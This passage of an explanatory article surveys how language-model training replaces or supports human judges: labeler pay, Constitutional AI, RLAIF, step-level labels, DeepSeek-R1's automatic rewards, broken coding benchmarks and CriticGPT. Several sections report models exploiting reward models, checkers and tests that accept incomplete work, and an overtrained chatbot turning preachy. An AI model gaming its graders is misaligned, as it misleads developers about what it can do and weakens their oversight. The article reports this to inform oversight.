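| Physicians at Mercor | $110 to $250 | September 2026 |
| Attorneys, in recruiters' advertisements | $400 | October 2026 |
| Law, medicine and finance, lowest- and highest-paying platforms | $24 and $300 | December 2026 |

In the 2017 robot experiments, the human judging for an Atari game cost about $36, which a physician at the top of Mercor's pay range would earn in under nine minutes.

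Advertised rates overstate what many people earn, because the work can stop at any time. 凤凰网 follows a writer it calls Katya, who had lost her marketing work to AI and joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. Nobody told her whose model she was training. Managers suspended the project after her second day and cancelled it a few days later. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Like most of the workers in the article, she asked for a pseudonym because she feared retaliation.

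Other complaints concern unpaid or underpaid work. Dagens PS relays a complaint from a worker who says a company closed their account over alleged cheating, which they deny, and withheld $3,000. The site also cites an April 2026 report about a company that promised Swedish-speaking labelers at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how common such problems are.

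Mercor requires contractors to install software that tracks their working time. Mint reports that the software is partly meant to stop them from using AI to evaluate the AI, which Mercor says it has caught some of them doing.

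## Replacing human judges of text with models and automatic checks

Mercor tries to stop its contractors from letting AI do their judging, but developers have deliberately used language models as judges since at least 2022. With *AI feedback*, a model supplies the comparisons or grades that people would otherwise provide. A *verifiable reward* needs no judge because software checks whether an answer matches a known result or a program passes its tests. Both methods can score millions of answers without a person reading them. People still write most of the principles, problems and tests, and a mistake in one of these can affect every answer that depends on it.

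### Constitutional AI

The AI company Anthropic wanted a chatbot that would decline harmful requests, without paying people to label harmful answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so it often helped with harmful requests too. They wrote 16 principles for criticising and rewriting answers, then let the model apply them:

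1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. Software picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its own answer. The model objects that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer, this time advising against hacking. Steps 2 and 3 run four times for each prompt.
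4. A model that has only learned to predict text trains to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. For large models, asking for a rewrite without any criticism worked almost as well.

The second stage is RLHF with a model in place of the human labeler. The chatbot writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and a feedback model picks the better one according to one drawn from a second set of 16 principles. The training label is a percentage. If the feedback model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.2, the label is 0.6 / 0.8 = 75% for A.

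When the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose, its labels were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the chatbot learned to give extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these labels to between 40% and 60%. This helps because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 99% trains the reward model towards a gap of ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.6 between the two answers' scores, while a label of 60% trains it towards a gap of only ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41.

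The method removed human labels only for harmlessness. The feedback model made 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, but people still made 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, or 43% of all comparisons. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model wrote the rest.

Crowdworkers who chatted with both models found the new chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The new chatbot also explained its objections, whereas the older one often just said that it couldn't answer. But the people who labelled the older chatbot's training data had been picking the less harmful answer, which rewarded evasion. In the final test, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply if both were equally harmless. Training the older chatbot on new human labels made under that instruction might have closed part of the gap.

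With too much training, the chatbot became preachy and told many users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Changing a few sentences is much faster than collecting new human labels, but it gives the people who write those sentences a lot of influence. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles ad hoc, and think a wider group should write them in future.

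### AI feedback compared with human feedback

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google made a fairer comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* by having a model, PaLM 2, judge pairs of texts that people had already judged. They trained one reward model on the human choices and another on PaLM 2's choices, then used each to train the same small language model. People then judged the results.

| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback | Starting model |
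|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% | n/a |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% | n/a |
| Replies judged harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

People chose the summaries of the model trained on AI feedback over those of the model trained on human feedback 50% of the time, and its helpful replies 52% of the time. Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling with a model cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. The models and prices are now out of date, but the experiment showed early on that AI feedback could match feedback from ordinary labellers on tasks that ordinary readers can judge.

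The 12-point lead on harmlessness is harder to interpret because the human labels came from Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers, whose standards may have differed from those of Google's evaluators. It does not show that a model is generally better than people at recognising harm.

Model judges also have biases, such as favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues reduced this bias by having the model compare every pair twice, in opposite orders, and averaging the results. If PaLM 2 picks a summary 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label is 60%.

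PaLM 2 agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73% to 77% agreement between people that Stiennon and colleagues had measured. However, the PaLM 2 test included only pairs on which the original labeler had been very confident, so it was probably easier. PaLM 2 agreed with people less often on the other two tasks, at about 69% and 72% with the best instructions.

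Even the smallest version of PaLM 2, which agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, was useful as a judge. People preferred a model trained on its judgments to the starting model 68% of the time. As with human labelers, a judge's random mistakes partly cancel out, but its consistent ones do not. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, treats the effect of a judge's bias on later training as a central question.

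More recent work, such as *RubricBench* and Mahmoud and colleagues' tests on medical answers, found that model judges often fail on harder material. Lee and colleagues themselves recommend trained human experts as the standard for medicine and law.

### Labels for every step of a solution

In mathematics, software can replace human opinion by comparing a model's final answer with the correct one. But a language model can reach the correct answer by making two mistakes that cancel out. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether it was worth paying people to check the reasoning.

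The OpenAI team showed labelers a model's solutions to problems from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics questions. Labelers marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and the researchers used the labels only up to the first mistake. The training set contained 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. At ten seconds per step, the labeling would take people who could follow the mathematics about 2,200 hours.

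A reward model learned to predict the probability that each step of a solution was correct. Its score for the solution is the product of these probabilities. If ten steps each have a 98% chance of being correct, the score is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. If one of those steps instead has a 30% chance, the score falls to 0.25.

Lightman and colleagues did not use this score for reinforcement learning. They had a fixed model write many solutions to each problem and let the reward model pick one. On 500 test problems from MATH, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, they compared three ways of choosing from 100 solutions:

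| How the solution was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on step labels | 72.9% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 63.8% |
| Most common final answer | 61.3% |

The two reward models were trained on different data, however. The one trained on final answers had about ten times as many solutions. For the other, labelers concentrated on wrong solutions that the current reward model scored highly, and smaller experiments suggested that selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

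To make the comparison fairer, the researchers replaced the human labelers with the large model trained on step labels, and trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions. Step labels still worked better than final-answer labels. Part of the advantage came from solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, because a final-answer check marks these as correct.

Researchers have since tried to get the benefit of step labels without having people write them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model only for predicting whether a whole solution is correct. A model that finds the faulty step is more likely to predict correctly, so it learns to check steps without step labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites work that trains step checkers with formal verification tools instead of people.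 A trained checker can still be wrong, whatever the source of its labels, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly against one may exploit its errors without reasoning any better.

### DeepSeek-R1 and checked answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided trained judge models for mathematics and code because it had seen models exploit them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which learned to reason from automatic rewards alone. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. For a mathematics problem, an answer earned 1 if its final result matched the reference and 0 otherwise. A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning and answer in the right places, but neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

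DeepSeek used GRPO, the algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues later used with rubrics. It gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.

- The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, so training makes it more likely.
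- Each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58, so training makes it less likely.

If two of the four answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one gets −1. If only one answer in 16 is correct, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero.

Every step in an answer gets the same advantage, so a good step in a failed solution also becomes less likely. Over many attempts, good steps should appear more often in successful solutions and so become more likely overall. The group average also replaces PPO's value function, which for a language model is usually another network of similar size to the model itself.

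R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. A person marking one answer a minute would need almost 89,000 hours.

### The people behind DeepSeek-R1

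R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1 a better product, DeepSeek paid annotators to rewrite some of this reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, using their work as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek later trained R1 on about 800,000 worked examples. Roughly 200,000 of them covered tasks such as writing and translation, and annotators helped check outputs for accuracy.

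The first set of rewritten examples made the model easier to use but worse at mathematics. Its AIME score fell from 77.9% to 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the set. Further training brought the final score to 79.8%.

The reinforcement learning data also show how far the automatic checks reached:

| Type of question | Number | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer |
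| Programming contests and bug fixes | 25,000 | Software tests |
| Multiple-choice science | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic check |
| Helpfulness | 66,000 | Reward model trained on a language model's comparisons |
| Harmlessness | 12,000 | Reward model trained on answers marked safe or unsafe |

Only 53% of these questions had an automatic check. For helpfulness, DeepSeek's V3 model replaced the human labelers. It compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. The company used these reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer led R1 to exploit them.

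That final stage raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a helpfulness test judged by GPT-4, from 75.6 to 92.3. But V3 had made its comparisons using ArenaHard's prompt format, so some of the gain may come from R1 learning to write answers that this kind of judge rates highly.

Even R1-Zero depended on human work. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which labelers had helped train. Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero much better at using what it had learned from this text.

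### What automatic checks cannot judge

A check has to accept every good answer and reject bad ones. This is fairly easy when the answer is a number, but DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check automatically. Software can check a proof written in a formal language, in which every step must follow explicit rules. Most proofs are in ordinary prose, so a person or a model has to translate them first. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original, or the software may approve a proof of the wrong theorem.

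Advice and creative writing often have no single correct answer to check a response against. Software can count the words in a letter of condolence but can't measure whether it will comfort the reader. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used human-made examples, followed by only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to such tasks, though writing good rubrics often requires specialists.

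Even a correct answer may be a lucky guess. A model that picks at random among four options on a science question will be right about one time in four. In the example above, that lucky answer would get the full advantage of +1.73, and training would reinforce whatever reasoning came before it.

### Faulty tests

Programming looks like an ideal subject for automatic checks, but a test can reject a working program or accept a broken one. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of tasks in which a model has to change real software, and hidden tests check the result. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. The audit found four main faults:

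- Some tests demanded particular details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions.
- Some instructions left out requirements that the model could not reasonably infer.
- Some tests checked too little and accepted incomplete work.
- Some instructions pointed the model toward the wrong behaviour.

The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70%, so at least 10 percentage points must have come from broken tasks. Some of these passes may be genuine solutions, but others may be incomplete work that the tests did not detect.

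OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro only five months earlier, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole set, even though OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified to remove faulty tasks.

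Both audits examined tests used to measure models, but training tasks often come from similar sources. DeepSeek's 8,000 bug fixes, for example, used problem reports and tests from the software site GitHub. Suppose a model writes four working programs and a hidden test requires a function name that only one of them happens to use. That program gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58, so the model learns to guess names. If a test accepts incomplete work, the model learns to leave work unfinished.

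Developers can use known incorrect solutions to make better tests. For contest problems without public tests, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek discarded cases that correct solutions failed, then kept those that exposed errors in incorrect solutions. This reduced the work of writing tests, but it relied on programs already known to be right or wrong.

### Models that help people judge

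Models can also help human judges find mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out errors in code written by ChatGPT. People can't reliably grade criticism of mistakes they haven't noticed, so OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe them. The contractors then ranked several criticisms of the altered code, knowing what a good one should mention. OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT with ordinary RLHF.

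CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they lacked specialist knowledge, for instance of particular software libraries. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own rather than planted, people preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

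CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial ones more often than people did. Contractors who edited its reviews found more problems than unaided contractors and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. This suggests people are still useful for rejecting bad criticism, even when a model is better at finding faults.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it flagged a problem, a second person who read its criticism substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when the second person saw no criticism. Some of this difference arises because CriticGPT picked out suspicious answers, and confident criticism may also have misled some raters. The researchers did not test whether the improved labels produce a better chatbot, because the experiment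 would have cost too much.

In a newer comparison, OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro used an automatic filter to flag 286 tasks, which the company then reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before they could consult the automatic analysis.

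| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all tasks whose tests checked too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

Using agents took much less human work than using engineers, who had to complete 1,430 separate reviews. But the engineers found more faults, especially tests that accepted incomplete work. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both may have missed some broken tasks.

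Assistance becomes harder to trust when the work is beyond the judge's ability. McAleese and colleagues expect that even seasoned experts will eventually be unable to assess models' answers reliably. A critic helps as long as checking its claim is easier than finding the fault. A programmer who would have missed a security hole can often confirm it once someone points to the line. But when a fault is spread across a large program, the critic's explanation may be as hard to check as the program itself. Planted bugs don't solve this, because people can only plant faults they understand. A second critic could check the first, but McAleese and colleagues don't know whether adding more layers would work.
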